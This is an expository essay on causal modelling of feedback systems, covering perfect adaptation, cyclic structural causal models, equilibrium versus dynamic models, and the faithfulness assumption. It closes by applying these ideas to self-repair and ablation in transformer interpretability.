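### Perfect adaptation

In the tub without a leak, the outflow adapts perfectly to the size of the drain. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) defines perfect adaptation as responding at first to a lasting change, then returning to the original value as the system reaches equilibrium again. The paper uses the term only for systems in which this return doesn't depend on finely tuned parameters. The tub meets this condition because the outflow goes back to 10 for any drain size, as long as the tub neither overflows nor runs dry.

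Perfect adaptation is a relation between one variable and one kind of disturbance. The depth doesn't adapt to the change in the drain, since it settles at 2.5 instead of 5. The outflow doesn't adapt to changes in the tap either. If the inflow rises from 10 to 20, the outflow also settles at 20 instead of 10.

A model of viral infection behaves in the same way. The virus turns healthy target cells into infected ones, and infected cells stimulate an immune response that kills them. The immune response E changes at the rate

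(a × infected cells − d) × E

where a measures how strongly infected cells stimulate the response and d how fast it fades. An active immune response can stop changing only if the number of infected cells equals d/a. With the values that Blom and Mooij simulate, this is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. If the body produces more target cells, infections rise for a while, the immune response grows, and the number of infected cells returns to 2.5. The lasting change is in the strength of the immune response.

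Blom and Mooij give a condition for finding perfect adaptation without running a simulation. They build two causal ordering graphs, one from the equations that describe the system as it changes and one from the equations at equilibrium. If arrows lead from a disturbance to a variable in the first graph but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly to that disturbance.

In the tub example, pressure and outflow take time to adjust, so depth, pressure and outflow each have a rate equation. The graph for the changing system matches each rate equation to its own variable. Outflow affects the rate of change of depth, depth affects that of pressure, and pressure affects that of outflow. These effects form a loop, so the three variables belong to a single cluster, which K can influence. The equilibrium graph, however, has no path from K to outflow, so outflow adapts perfectly to changes in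 K.

The two graphs differ because the depth doesn't appear in the formula for its own rate of change, inflow − outflow. Setting that rate to zero therefore gives an equation that determines the outflow rather than the depth. The leak adds the depth to the equation, which is why the leaky tub adapts only approximately.

The condition assumes that the system settles, that its equations have a unique solution, and that a path in the changing system's graph produces a response, with no exact cancellation. Some systems adapt perfectly without meeting the condition. In one model of an enzyme reaction, raw material arrives at a constant rate k₀, binds to an enzyme to form a complex, and leaves the complex as product at the rate k₂ × complex. At equilibrium, material has to leave as fast as it arrives, so the amount of complex is k₀/k₂ however readily the raw material binds. The level of product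 therefore adapts perfectly to the binding rate. The balance between arrival and departure is not one of the original equilibrium equations, and the graph that Blom and Mooij draw from those equations contains a path from the binding rate to the product. The path disappears once they add two of the equations, which gives k₀ = k₂ × complex.

### The graph of independences

Researchers often don't know a system's equations and have only data. Suppose they measure many bathtubs at equilibrium, with taps and drains that vary independently. Across these tubs, outflow is uncorrelated with drain size, while pressure depends on both. Given a tub's pressure, its drain size provides no further information about its depth.

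Blom and colleagues summarize such facts in a second graph, the Markov ordering graph. They build it from the causal ordering graph by removing the equations and keeping only the arrows between variables. For the tub, the graph is inflow → outflow → pressure → depth, with K → pressure, which is the same ordering that Simon's procedure gives. Causal discovery algorithms, which infer causes from patterns of statistical independence, recover this graph from equilibrium data.

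The Markov ordering graph doesn't show where an intervention enters the system. Suppose someone moves the tub to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, so the pressure equation becomes pressure = depth / 6. The tub still has to drain 10 units, so with K = 2 the pressure settles at 5 again, and the depth rises from 5 to 30. The causal ordering graph predicts this. It groups the pressure equation with the depth, so a change to that equation can affect only the depth. Someone who reads the Markov ordering graph as a causal graph would wrongly expect the change to alter the pressure first and then the depth.

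The causal structure that a statistical search finds therefore depends on when the data were collected. Dash demonstrated this with a simulated piston resting on a gas. Just after a disturbance, the piston's height and the temperature determine the gas pressure, which determines the upward force on the piston. After the piston settles, its weight determines the force, the force determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the height. A discovery algorithm could recover the first structure from snapshots taken at the start of each run and the second from snapshots taken at the end. With the real gas law, its success on the settled data peaked at about 2,000 records. Dash suspected that the cause was the algorithm's statistical test, which assumes linear relationships. When he replaced the gas with a spring, which behaves linearly, the algorithm became steadily more reliable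 on both kinds of data as the number of records grew.

Researchers disagree about whether an equilibrium model is causal if it fails to predict what happens when someone holds the depth or the piston's height at a chosen value.

### Detecting adaptation in data

The simplest way to detect perfect adaptation is to change something and record the variables over time. When that isn't possible, Blom and Mooij offer a test that uses only equilibrium data. The experimenter makes a lasting change to the mechanism behind one variable's rate of change, for instance by altering a parameter, and waits for the system to settle. Either of two results shows that the system is capable of perfect adaptation:

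- The variable whose mechanism the experimenter changed ends up with the same distribution of values as before.
- Some other variable changes that isn't downstream of it in the Markov ordering graph.

Widening the drain doesn't change the settled outflow, even though the drain is part of the mechanism behind it. In the infection model, the ordering at equilibrium is infected cells → target cells → immune response. If the immune response fades faster (a higher d), the settled number of infected cells changes, even though infected cells come before the immune response in the ordering.

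The test works only if the experimenter knows which mechanism the change acts on and the change affects everything downstream of that mechanism in the causal ordering graph. If the Markov ordering graph comes from data, the experimenter also has to assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection and not an exact cancellation.

Blom and Mooij applied these ideas to a chain of proteins that cells use to pass on signals. In the usual account, RAS activates RAF, RAF activates MEK, and MEK activates ERK. Their model adds negative feedback, in which active ERK slows the activation of RAS. It also assumes that the reactions that switch ERK on and off run close to full capacity, so that their speed hardly depends on the amount of ERK. The rate of change of active ERK is then approximately

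k × MEK − c

where k measures how strongly MEK activates ERK and c is constant. ERK is missing from its own rate equation, as depth is in the bathtub. At equilibrium this equation fixes MEK at c/k. The remaining equations then determine RAF, RAS and ERK in turn, so the ordering is MEK → RAF → RAS → ERK, and the first three proteins appear in the reverse of their usual order. A stronger outside stimulus changes the settled level of ERK, while RAS, RAF and MEK adapt perfectly.

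Surprisingly, the model predicts that drugs that inhibit MEK raise the level of active MEK. Such a drug makes each active MEK molecule less effective, which lowers k and therefore raises c/k. In the simulation, k falls from 1.1 to 1.0 and c is 0.84, so the level of active MEK rises from 0.76 to 0.84. RAF and RAS rise too. In a simple causal chain from RAF to MEK to ERK, without feedback, only ERK would change.

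Blom and Mooij compared both predictions with single-cell measurements that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005, a common benchmark for causal discovery algorithms. The inhibitor raised active RAF and MEK and lowered active ERK. Of the five features of the data they checked, the adaptive model matches four and the simple chain matches two. Neither model explains why the levels of MEK and ERK appear to be independent.

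This is good evidence for feedback from ERK to the earlier proteins, but weaker evidence that the adaptation is perfect, because feedback that only partly corrected a disturbance would also raise RAF and MEK when MEK is inhibited. If the adaptation were perfect, RAF should be independent of the inhibitor among cells with the same level of MEK. In the data it isn't (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸), although the dependence is far weaker than that of MEK on the inhibitor among cells with the same level of RAF (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁷). Blom and Mooij note that slightly imperfect adaptation would produce this pattern, but they draw no firm conclusion from it. Neither model explains well why another reagent, which should activate the whole chain, strongly reduced active MEK and left RAF and ERK at about the same levels. Blom and Mooij present their model as an illustration and don't claim it is realistic.

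When run on simulated data from the adaptive model, a simple causal discovery algorithm outputs that MEK causes RAF, although the accepted direction of activation is from RAF to MEK. Several research groups have reported the same kind of reversal in real protein data, and perfect adaptation is one possible explanation.

### Partial and exact restoration

Feedback can oppose a disturbance without completely removing its effect. James Watt's centrifugal governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines, is an example that many textbooks describe inaccurately. The engine turns a spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve. If a factory connects another loom, the engine slows, the balls drop, and the valve admits more steam, which offsets only part of the slowdown.

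Textbooks often present the governor as keeping the engine at a constant speed whatever the load. Weinberger shows that their own equations imply otherwise. The engine stops accelerating or slowing when the turning force from the steam equals the load. A heavier load therefore needs more steam, the valve lets in more steam only if the balls hang lower, and the balls hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. At equilibrium the causal ordering is

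load → steam → angle of the arms → speed

The speed is inversely proportional to the square root of a quantity that rises one for one with the load. If that quantity rises by 21%, the speed falls by about 9%. The governor makes the speed much less sensitive to load, but it couldn't work if the speed stayed exactly the same, because changes in speed move the valve. Weinberger concludes that the governor does match the supply of steam to the load exactly.

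Engineers call this proportional control, since the correction is proportional to the present error. Weinberger gives the steady-state formula

steam = k × (target speed − speed) + b

where k is the strength of the correction and b a fixed supply. Take a target of 100, k = 2 and b = 50. With a load of 50, the engine runs at exactly 100. With a load of 60, it needs 10 more units of steam, which the governor supplies only if the speed is 5 below the target, so the engine settles at 95. Increasing k to 10 brings the speed to 99. A stronger correction reduces the error, but no finite k removes it.

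Integral control does remove it, and cruise control in cars uses it to hold a set speed. The controller adds up the error over time and includes the running total in its correction:

steam = k × (target speed − speed) + kᵢ × (accumulated error)

The accumulated error keeps changing as long as the speed differs from the target, so the system can settle only at the target speed. When the load rises from 50 to 60, the engine slows. The accumulated error then grows until its term supplies 60 units instead of 50, and the speed returns to exactly 100.

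In the engine with integral control, the equilibrium equation for the accumulated error is speed = target speed, which determines the speed without reference to the load. The load determines the steam, and the steam determines the accumulated error. The causal ordering has no path from load to speed, so the speed adapts perfectly to the load. The governor's causal ordering does have such a path, through the steam and the angle of the arms.

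The bathtub has integral control built in, because its depth is the accumulated difference between inflow and outflow. A controller that accumulates error imperfectly behaves like the leaky tub. Suppose kᵢ is 1, k is still 2, and the accumulated error fades at a rate of 1% per unit of time. The system can now settle only if a small error remains to replace what fades. With a load of 50, the engine runs 0.49 below its target, and with a load of 60 it runs 0.59 below.

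## What does an intervention mean when variables affect each other in a loop?

A controller and the system it controls affect each other. Suppose that an air conditioner cools a room during a heatwave. Let u be how many degrees above its target the room would be without cooling, x how many degrees above the target it actually is, and y the excess that the thermostat measures. The air conditioner removes k degrees for every degree of measured excess, so

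x = u − k × y

y = x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = u / (1 + k). If u is 10 and k is 4, the room settles 2 degrees above its target. If the weather then adds 5 degrees, u rises to 15 and x rises to 3, so only 1 of the 5 degrees reaches the room. Any change in u changes x by that amount divided by 1 + k.

The intervention do(x = 0) replaces the equation for x, which contains the air conditioner's effect, so the thermostat reads 0 for any u and k. An experimenter who sets x to various values and records y will find that y always equals x, and will learn nothing about the air conditioner.

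The intervention do(y = 0) breaks the loop in another place. Someone could carry it out by cooling the thermostat until it reads the target temperature. The air conditioner then stops, x rises from 2 to 10, and any further change in the weather reaches the room in full.

Some interventions change a variable's equation but leave the loop running. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) studies interventions that multiply the right-hand side of an equation by a number a and then add a number b. The do-operator is the case a = 0. With a = 1 and b = 5, the room warms by 1 degree, as it does when the weather adds 5. With a = ½ and b = 0, the equation becomes x = ½ × (10 − 4x), so x falls only from 2 to 1.67, because the air conditioner works less hard in a cooler room.

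### Equations with no solution, or with several

A structural causal model (SCM) is cyclic if its causal graph contains a loop. Without loops, the equations always have exactly one solution, because we can calculate the variables one after another. When there is a loop, we have to solve some equations together, and *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that they may have no solution or more than one.

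The equations may have no solution. For example, an air conditioner wired backwards might heat the room by one degree for every degree of excess. Then k = −1 and the equations give x = u + x, which is impossible unless u is 0, in which case every value of x is a solution.

There may also be several. One of the examples that Bongers and colleagues use is equivalent to

x = y − y² + e²

y = x

where e is exogenous. These equations reduce to x² = e², so if e is 3, x can be 3 or −3, and the model doesn't determine which.

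An SCM is uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for every value of the exogenous variables, ignoring values that have zero probability. This property can disappear after an intervention. In another example from Bongers and colleagues,

x₁ = x₂ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

If all three exogenous variables equal 1, the only solution is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = −2. But do(x₃ = 1) leaves x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁ + 2, which contradict each other. x₁ and x₂ increase each other, and x₃ counteracts this in the original model but can't when it is held fixed. Holding x₂ fixed as well gives the model a solution again.

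Saha and colleagues therefore work with simple SCMs, a stricter class. In a simple SCM, if we fix any subset of the variables at any values, the equations for the remaining variables have exactly one solution, so no combination of do-interventions can leave the model without a solution. The air-conditioner model is simple for every k except −1.

A system may never reach its solution, even when that solution is unique. Let k be −2, so that the faulty unit adds 2 degrees for every degree of excess, and let u be 1. The formula gives x = 1 / (1 − 2) = −1, which would put the room 1 degree below its target on a slightly hot day. But if the unit adjusts once an hour to the latest reading, starting from x = 0, the excess goes 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing, because the heating makes the room hotter and a hotter room gets more heating. The solution at −1 is unstable, so the system would stay there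 only if it started exactly there.

Whether a solution is stable can depend on details that the equations omit. A correctly wired unit with k = 4 and u = 10 has its solution at x = 2. If it adjusts continuously, the excess settles at 2, but if it adjusts once an hour, the excess goes from 0 to 10, then to −30, then to 130. The structural equations are the same in both cases. Saha and colleagues prove that an SCM is simple if applying its equations to any two sets of values always brings them closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Repeated updating then converges too. This condition is sufficient for a model to be simple but not necessary, because the unit with k = 4 fails it and still has a simple model.

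### Deriving a cyclic model from rates of change

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start from the rates of change and derive the structural equations from them. Their method has three steps:

1. Write down the rate of change of each variable.
2. Set every rate to zero, and label each equation with the variable whose rate it described.
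3. Solve each equation for the variable on its label, treating the other variables as given.

For a continuously adjusting air conditioner, the rates might be

rate of change of x = u − k × y − x

rate of change of y = x − y

Setting the rates to zero and solving gives x = u − k × y and y = x, the equations we started with. We could solve 0 = x − y for either variable, so we need the labels to know that this equation came from the thermostat and is the one that do(y = 0) replaces. The derivation also loses information about speed, since the structural equations would be the same if the room warmed and cooled ten times as fast.

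In this framework, holding a variable fixed means keeping it at one value from the start onward. Mooij and colleagues imagine a controller that pushes the variable towards the chosen value in proportion to the error. Any finite constant of proportionality leaves some error, as with the steam engine's governor, so they let the constant grow without limit.

The method works only if the whole system settles to the same equilibrium from every starting state. The system must also settle when the direct causes of any one variable are held at any chosen values, because step 3 uses the value that variable would settle to. Mooij and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, intervening on the rates and then deriving the SCM gives the same result as deriving the SCM first and then intervening on it.

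A row of weights joined by springs between two walls meets the conditions if friction damps the motion. With two weights, identical springs and walls at 0 and 3, the weights rest at 1 and 2. Each weight settles halfway between its neighbours, so each one's position depends on the other's. Holding the left weight at 1.5 moves the right one to 2.25, and holding the right weight at 2.5 moves the left one to 1.25. The weights form a real causal loop, and the cyclic SCM predicts both results.

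A standard model of rabbits and wolves does not meet the conditions. The wolves eat the rabbits and then starve, the rabbits recover, and the two populations keep cycling around an equilibrium they never reach. An SCM derived from the equilibrium equations would give that equilibrium as a solution but would not represent the cycling.

The conditions also exclude some systems that settle. Mooij and colleagues point out that each variable has to appear in the equation for its own rate of change, since otherwise that equation can't determine its value. In the bathtub, depth changes at the rate inflow − outflow, which doesn't include depth. If someone held the outflow at 8 while the tap supplied 10, the water would keep rising. So if outflow is a separate variable, the method can't produce an SCM for the bathtub, even though the bathtub settles when left alone.

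### When the equilibrium depends on the starting point

Some systems always settle, but where they settle depends on where they started. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, prove that an SCM can't fully describe one of these, the enzyme reaction in which raw material binds to an enzyme, forms a complex and leaves as product. Let S be the amount of raw material, E the free enzyme and C the complex. With simple values for the reaction speeds,

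rate of change of S = 1 − S × E + C

rate of change of E = −S × E + 3C

rate of change of C = S × E − 3C

The last two rates always add up to zero, because enzyme only moves between its free and bound forms. The total E + C therefore never changes, and the final amounts depend on it:

| Intervention | Total enzyme at the start = 1 | Total enzyme at the start = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | S = 3, E = 0.5, C = 0.5 | S = 1, E = 1.5, C = 0.5 |
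| Hold S at 3 | E = 0.5, C = 0.5 | E = 1, C = 1 |
| Hold E at 1 | S = 1.5, C = 0.5 | S = 1.5, C = 0.5 |

The proof derives the equations an SCM would need. If someone holds E and C fixed, S settles at (1 + C) / E, so any correct SCM must contain an equation equivalent to S = (1 + C) / E. By the same reasoning, it must contain E = 3C / S and C = S × E / 3. These equations leave no room for any information about the starting amounts. But they have infinitely many solutions, including both sets of values in the top row of the table, and the SCM does not determine which one is right.

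Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models instead. A causal constraint is an equation together with a list of the interventions under which it still holds. For the enzyme, they add the constraint

E + C = total enzyme at the start

which holds unless someone fixes E or C. A structural equation is a special case, a constraint that holds unless someone fixes the variable on its left-hand side. The authors' everyday example is a market in which supply equals demand unless a government fixes the price. Someone can intervene on supply or demand and the equality will return, so it doesn't belong to either of those variables.

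Causal constraints can also show that an intervention leaves the system without an equilibrium. Without an intervention, the complex can settle only at 0.5, the amount at which product forms as fast as raw material arrives. If someone holds it at 0.4, the difference between S and E grows by 0.2 per unit of time forever. The constraints then contradict each other, so the model correctly has no solution.

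Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for every dynamical system that has a unique path from each starting point, but the model in their proof only lists where the system ends up under each possible intervention. To write a compact model like the one for the enzyme, someone has to find the conserved quantities. Causal constraints models also lack the simple graphs that make SCMs easy to read. Whether an SCM fails depends on which variables we include. If nobody can intervene on the complex, an SCM for the remaining substances describes the reaction completely, as long as the starting amount of enzyme is one of its exogenous variables.

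### Four things to do to a piston

Blom and colleagues also apply causal constraints to the gas law, which holds whatever anyone does to the gas. In units that make its constant 1, the law is

pressure × volume = temperature

Put the gas in a cylinder under a movable piston, with a weight on top and a vacuum above. A heat bath keeps the temperature at 12, and the weight is heavy enough that the gas needs a pressure of 3 to support it. The volume settles at 4. Four kinds of action have these results:

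| Action | Settled volume | Settled pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Push the piston down once and release it | 4 | 3 |
| Double the weight | 2 | 6 |
| Pin the piston at a volume of 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Pull the pin out again (with the original weight) | 4 | 3 |

A one-off push changes the system's state but none of its mechanisms, so the piston returns to where it was. Doubling the weight makes a lasting change to a mechanism, so the piston settles at a new equilibrium. The pin holds the volume fixed, which turns the cylinder into a sealed container. Removing the pin lets the volume respond to the weight again.

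Doubling the weight and inserting the pin give the same volume and pressure, but the two cylinders behave differently afterwards. If the heat bath warms from 12 to 18, the gas under the doubled weight stays at a pressure of 6 and expands to a volume of 3, while the pinned gas stays at a volume of 2 and its pressure rises to 9. The causal ordering therefore differs between the two cylinders, as it does between any gas under a movable piston and any gas in a rigid container.

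### The dispute between Dash and Weinberger

Suppose a researcher observes many free pistons at rest, with various weights and temperatures, and infers the ordering weight → pressure → volume ← temperature. The researcher then asks what the pressure would be if someone pinned the piston at a volume of 2. Applying do(volume = 2) to this model removes only the arrows into volume, so the model predicts that the weight will keep the pressure at 3, when the real pressure is 6.

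Dash traces the error to the order of two operations, manipulation and equilibration, which don't commute. Manipulation holds a variable fixed. Equilibration sets a variable's rates of change to zero and works out the causal ordering again. We get the right answer if we start from the equations for the moving piston, hold the volume fixed and then let everything else settle, but the wrong one if we let the piston settle first and then hold the volume fixed in the resulting model. Anyone who learns a causal model from equilibrium data and then uses it to predict interventions is letting the system settle first.

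Another of Dash's examples shows a worse mistake. In a more detailed version of the equilibrium model, the force on the underside of the piston determines the pressure, so a larger force appears to mean a higher pressure and a smaller volume. Someone who wanted to lower the piston might therefore push hard on its underside, for instance with a platform that rises through the chamber, but the piston would accelerate upwards and out of the cylinder. Dash asks readers to imagine that the variable was the level of cancer in a group of patients instead of the piston's height.

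This danger isn't visible in the equilibrium model, but Dash also gives a way to spot it in a model that includes rates of change. A variable can settle only if its value affects its own rate of change, directly or through other variables. The piston's height affects its own rate of change through the pressure and the force on the piston's underside. Holding that force fixed cuts the only such path, so the piston has no equilibrium unless the forces on it happen to balance.

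Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, accepts these results but not the conclusion that the equilibrium model is defective. Dash's argument relies on the manipulation postulate, the principle that holding a variable fixed should at most remove the arrows into it. Inserting the pin violates this principle because it also adds arrows from volume and temperature to pressure. But the sealed-container model has a matching limitation, since it can't predict what happens when someone pulls the pin out. The do-operator represents inserting the pin, and an equilibrium model has no operator for removing it. So only the piston model makes a false prediction, but Weinberger argues that this reflects a gap in the notation and not a difference between the models, each of which is correct for its own apparatus.

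On this view, there was no reason to expect the operations to commute. The do-operator clamps the volume permanently, so the system reaches a different equilibrium from the one it would reach if left free. Dash motivates the question by describing a manipulation as a shock that takes the system out of equilibrium. But after only a shock, like the one-off push, the piston would return, and the equilibrium model would correctly predict where it settles.

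Mooij and colleagues prove that intervening before deriving a model gives the same result as intervening afterward. This doesn't contradict Dash, because the theorem doesn't apply to the piston. If pressure is a separate variable and someone holds it at a value that doesn't match the weight, the volume never settles, so the piston fails the theorem's stability conditions. Their method also keeps each equation attached to the variable whose rate it came from, while Dash's equilibration reassigns the equations.

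Dash and Weinberger both expect a pressure of 6 in the pinned cylinder, and both derive it from the model of the moving piston. They disagree about whether a model that gets this pressure wrong should be called causal. Dash has the stronger practical argument, because someone who has only equilibrium data may not know which variables have to stay free, and a false prediction is more dangerous than no prediction. Weinberger concedes this limitation and recommends using dynamic models to identify the variables that nobody should hold fixed.

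Weinberger is right, though, that one false prediction doesn't make the rest of the model false. The piston model correctly predicts that heating the gas changes its volume but not its pressure, and that adding weight changes both. A model of the sealed container would get both predictions wrong for a free piston.

Weinberger's defence is weakest on the arrow from pressure to volume. The direct test would be to change the pressure and watch the volume respond. But while the piston is moving, adding weight changes the pressure by changing the volume, and pushing on the underside destroys the equilibrium. Weinberger admits that there is no physical action that everyone would accept as an intervention on pressure, and offers an indirect argument. When the piston moves freely, the settled pressure doesn't depend on temperature, but the volume at any given pressure does, so temperature must be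 changing how volume responds to pressure. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on much the same reasoning from independence that produced the causal ordering. It won't persuade someone who doubts that such reasoning reveals causes at equilibrium, and Weinberger notes that Blom and Mooij deny that graphs of this kind have a causal interpretation.

### Transient and lasting effects

The difference between pushing a system and changing how it works also affects what a clinical trial can show. In *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) use a simulated tumour that grows quickly, then levels off at a volume of 0.85. On day 10, a treatment cuts the tumour back to its day 0 size, and it regrows along the same curve, ten days behind. From their equation, the treated tumour is smaller by 0.20 on day 20 but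 by only 0.003 on day 50. A trial would therefore find a large effect if it measured tumours on day 20, but almost none if it measured them on day 50.

Steele and colleagues add a second kind of null effect to the usual one. A treatment has a null effect on the *dynamics* if the untreated system could have followed the same path from some other starting state or starting time. The treatment above meets this definition, because an untreated tumour ten days younger would have grown the same way. Changing a parameter, however, can produce paths that the original system could never follow. In a version of the model with two competing types of cell, lowering the maximum volume of one type from 0.8 to 0.2 on day 20 makes both types grow along new curves.

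Steele and colleagues define effects on the dynamics by whether a mechanism changes, although the paper's title suggests a distinction based on how long an effect lasts. A one-off push can have permanent results without changing a mechanism. In the enzyme reaction, adding one unit of free enzyme raises the total from 1 to 2 and permanently lowers the raw material from 3 to 1, but the reaction works exactly as before. Steele and colleagues count such cases as null effects on the dynamics. Widening the bathtub's drain permanently changes a mechanism, yet the outflow returns to its old value. An experimenter therefore needs to find out both whether a mechanism changed and whether the outcome stayed changed. The paper doesn't yet offer a method for estimating effects on the dynamics from real data.

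### Which actions count as interventions?

The argument over the piston assumes that inserting a pin is an intervention on volume. A defender of the piston model could deny this by saying that the pin also interferes with how the weight determines the pressure. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how easily this kind of defence becomes circular.

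The paper begins with an imaginary conversation between Sofia and Omar. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened on A, and asks him to try again. Omar tries other actions until one sets B to 5 without changing A, and Sofia takes this as confirmation of her prediction. But if an action counts as an intervention on B only when A stays the same, her prediction can't fail, even if B causes A.

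Under the natural rule, an action counts as an intervention if it sets the chosen variables correctly, leaves every other variable's dependence on its causes unchanged, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for models without loops, an action meets this rule for a given intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction. Every such model that fits the passive observations therefore passes every test.

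The problem isn't specific to that rule. It follows from four conditions that each seem reasonable:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
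- An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the model's graph doesn't count as an intervention.

Suppose an action counts as intervention A. By the fourth condition, the action's results fit the graph, so the model contains an intervention B that predicts exactly those results. The third condition allows us to bring in B, and by the first condition, the action counts as B too. The second condition then requires A and B to have the same predicted results, so the original prediction was correct. A model can therefore fail a test only if we give up at least one of the four conditions.

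Each solution has a drawback. We could drop the second condition and count any action that sets B to 5 as an intervention on B, whatever else it does, as long as it creates no new dependencies. Omar's first attempt would then refute Sofia's model, but it would do so even if A does cause B and Omar was just clumsy.

Under the last condition, the pin isn't an intervention, because it creates a dependency that the piston model's graph rules out. Pressure doesn't depend on temperature when the piston is free, but it does when the pin is in. The wrong prediction of 3 therefore doesn't count against the model. Weinberger uses a physical criterion instead, under which the pin is an intervention on volume because it affects the pressure only through the volume. This criterion doesn't depend on the piston model's predictions, so the wrong prediction does count against the model. Jørgensen and colleagues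 don't consider cyclic models, but the same precaution applies to such models. The experimenter has to decide whether the pin counts as an intervention on volume before reading the pressure gauge.

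## Which parts of the equilibrium theory apply to neural networks?

Most of the difficulties with pistons and air conditioners come from feedback, which a single forward pass doesn't have. Replacing head A's output on a given prompt therefore produces exactly one margin, without the network having to settle into an equilibrium.

Simon's causal ordering adds little for neural networks. Each equation in a forward pass contains only one variable that earlier equations haven't determined, so solving the equations in turn recovers the order of the layers. The causal arrows can't reverse the way they do when a draining bathtub reaches equilibrium. Dash's warning about equilibrium models doesn't apply either, because nobody derived the network's equations by letting it reach equilibrium.

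Even the circularity in Sofia and Omar's argument is easier to avoid in neural networks. People can dispute whether a physical action counts as an intervention on B, but a researcher who overwrites a head's output can check in the code which value changed. The dispute arises again only if the researcher describes the change by its meaning, for instance as "removing the name", because the overwritten vector may have carried other information.

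"Replacing A's output in this way lowers the margin by 0.6" is therefore a well-defined claim with one right answer. But a small total effect doesn't show that A plays a small role. That inference relies on something close to the faithfulness assumption, which causation researchers have argued about for decades.

### Causes without correlations

Faithfulness is the assumption that a cause and its effect are always statistically dependent. Causal discovery algorithms need such an assumption because a graph with arrows between every pair of variables is compatible with any data. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) distinguishes two ways faithfulness fails.

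One is cancelling paths. Suppose an hour of exercise burns 300 calories but makes someone hungry enough to eat 300 more. Exercise affects the person's calorie balance along two paths, and the total effect is zero. In general, if X affects Y both directly and through M,

M = βX + noise

Y = αX + γM + noise

then the total effect of X on Y is α + βγ, which is zero only if α = −βγ. The usual defence of faithfulness is that such an exact match is infinitely unlikely. Weinberger points out that this depends on where the numbers come from. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel, a city improves its roads, expects people to drive faster, and hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths the same. The two effects cancel because someone arranged it.

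The other kind of failure is homeostasis, in which a system returns to its old state after a disturbance. If a steam engine briefly takes on extra load, it slows, its governor opens the valve, and the speed recovers. A hundred time steps later, the speed no longer depends on the brief load, although a chain of causes connects them. The parameters don't have to match exactly for this to happen. A damped pendulum, for example, comes back to rest whatever its length or weight. Weinberger therefore concludes that the defence based on improbability doesn't work here and that such failures must be widespread.

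The recovery in this example depends on the disturbance being temporary, because a lasting increase in load changes the speed of an engine with a governor. Steele and colleagues make the same point about their simulated tumour. Once it has regrown, its size is independent of treatment, so a causal graph with an arrow from treatment to final size violates faithfulness.

Exact cancellation of paths is also harder to detect from data than homeostatic failure, because a false graph in which X and Y are unrelated causes of M fits the data perfectly. Homeostatic failures leave patterns of independence that no graph fits, so researchers can at least tell that something is wrong.

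### Self-repair as cancellation

Neither Weinberger nor McGrath and colleagues ask which of these failures self-repair resembles, so this comparison is an analogy and not a published result. The toy circuit fits the case of cancelling paths almost exactly. Let A be 1 when the head works and 0 after its removal. Changing A from 0 to 1 directly adds 2.0 to the margin and lowers C's contribution by 1.4, so the total effect is α + βγ = 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6. This holds whether C is a backup or an opponent.

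C also can't correct its errors the way a thermostat does, because it reads the residual stream once, adds its output, and can't then read the final margin and adjust that output. It is more like a heating system with a sensor outside the house and no thermometer inside. Such a system can keep the rooms comfortable if someone has set it well, but it can't correct a wrong setting.

The measured shares support this. The air conditioner always leaves some of the disturbance, so the share it restores never reaches 100%. Two separately set paths can restore 100% or more. Three of the Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested restored between 104% and 128% of the loss.

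Some parts of a transformer look more like homeostasis. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small responds to the residual stream's current prediction and reduces it, much as a thermostat responds to the current temperature, although the head acts only once per pass. Repeated corrections would be closer to homeostasis. If each of ten layers removed 30% of the remaining disturbance, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, would survive, and the result would hardly depend on the exact percentage. The correction between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found may be an example of this process, but it is selective, and GPT-2 compensates strongly without it. On present evidence, self-repair in the well-studied cases is mostly cancellation.

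Training gives us good reason to expect paths with opposite signs in a neural network, but little reason to expect them to cancel exactly. The standard argument that exact cancellation is rare assumes that nobody chose the parameters to match, but training sets them all together, by repeatedly measuring the model's prediction error and adjusting every weight. This is a feedback loop, like the one in the city with its police budget, where Weinberger suggests that many policymakers would in practice watch the number of deaths and hire in response. However, training ends before anyone runs the ablation, and it is designed to reduce prediction error on ordinary text, not to preserve the margin when a head is removed. The name-movers are consistent with inexact cancellation, since removing all three reduces the margin by a small but measurable amount.

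Two paths that nearly cancel are enough to mislead someone who ranks components by ablation. Someone with only data on X, M and Y may never discover the cancellation, but a researcher studying a network can expose it by removing A while holding C at the output it has in the intact network.

Classifying self-repair as cancellation also affects whether we can call the component a cause of the output. Weinberger argues that in homeostatic systems, the short-term cause is, in a real sense, not a cause of the long-term outcome. For example, turning on an oven doesn't cause the long-run temperature of a room with a thermostat. With cancelling paths, X clearly affects Y along each path, and the only difficulty is detecting those effects.

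### Changing one layer or holding a direction fixed

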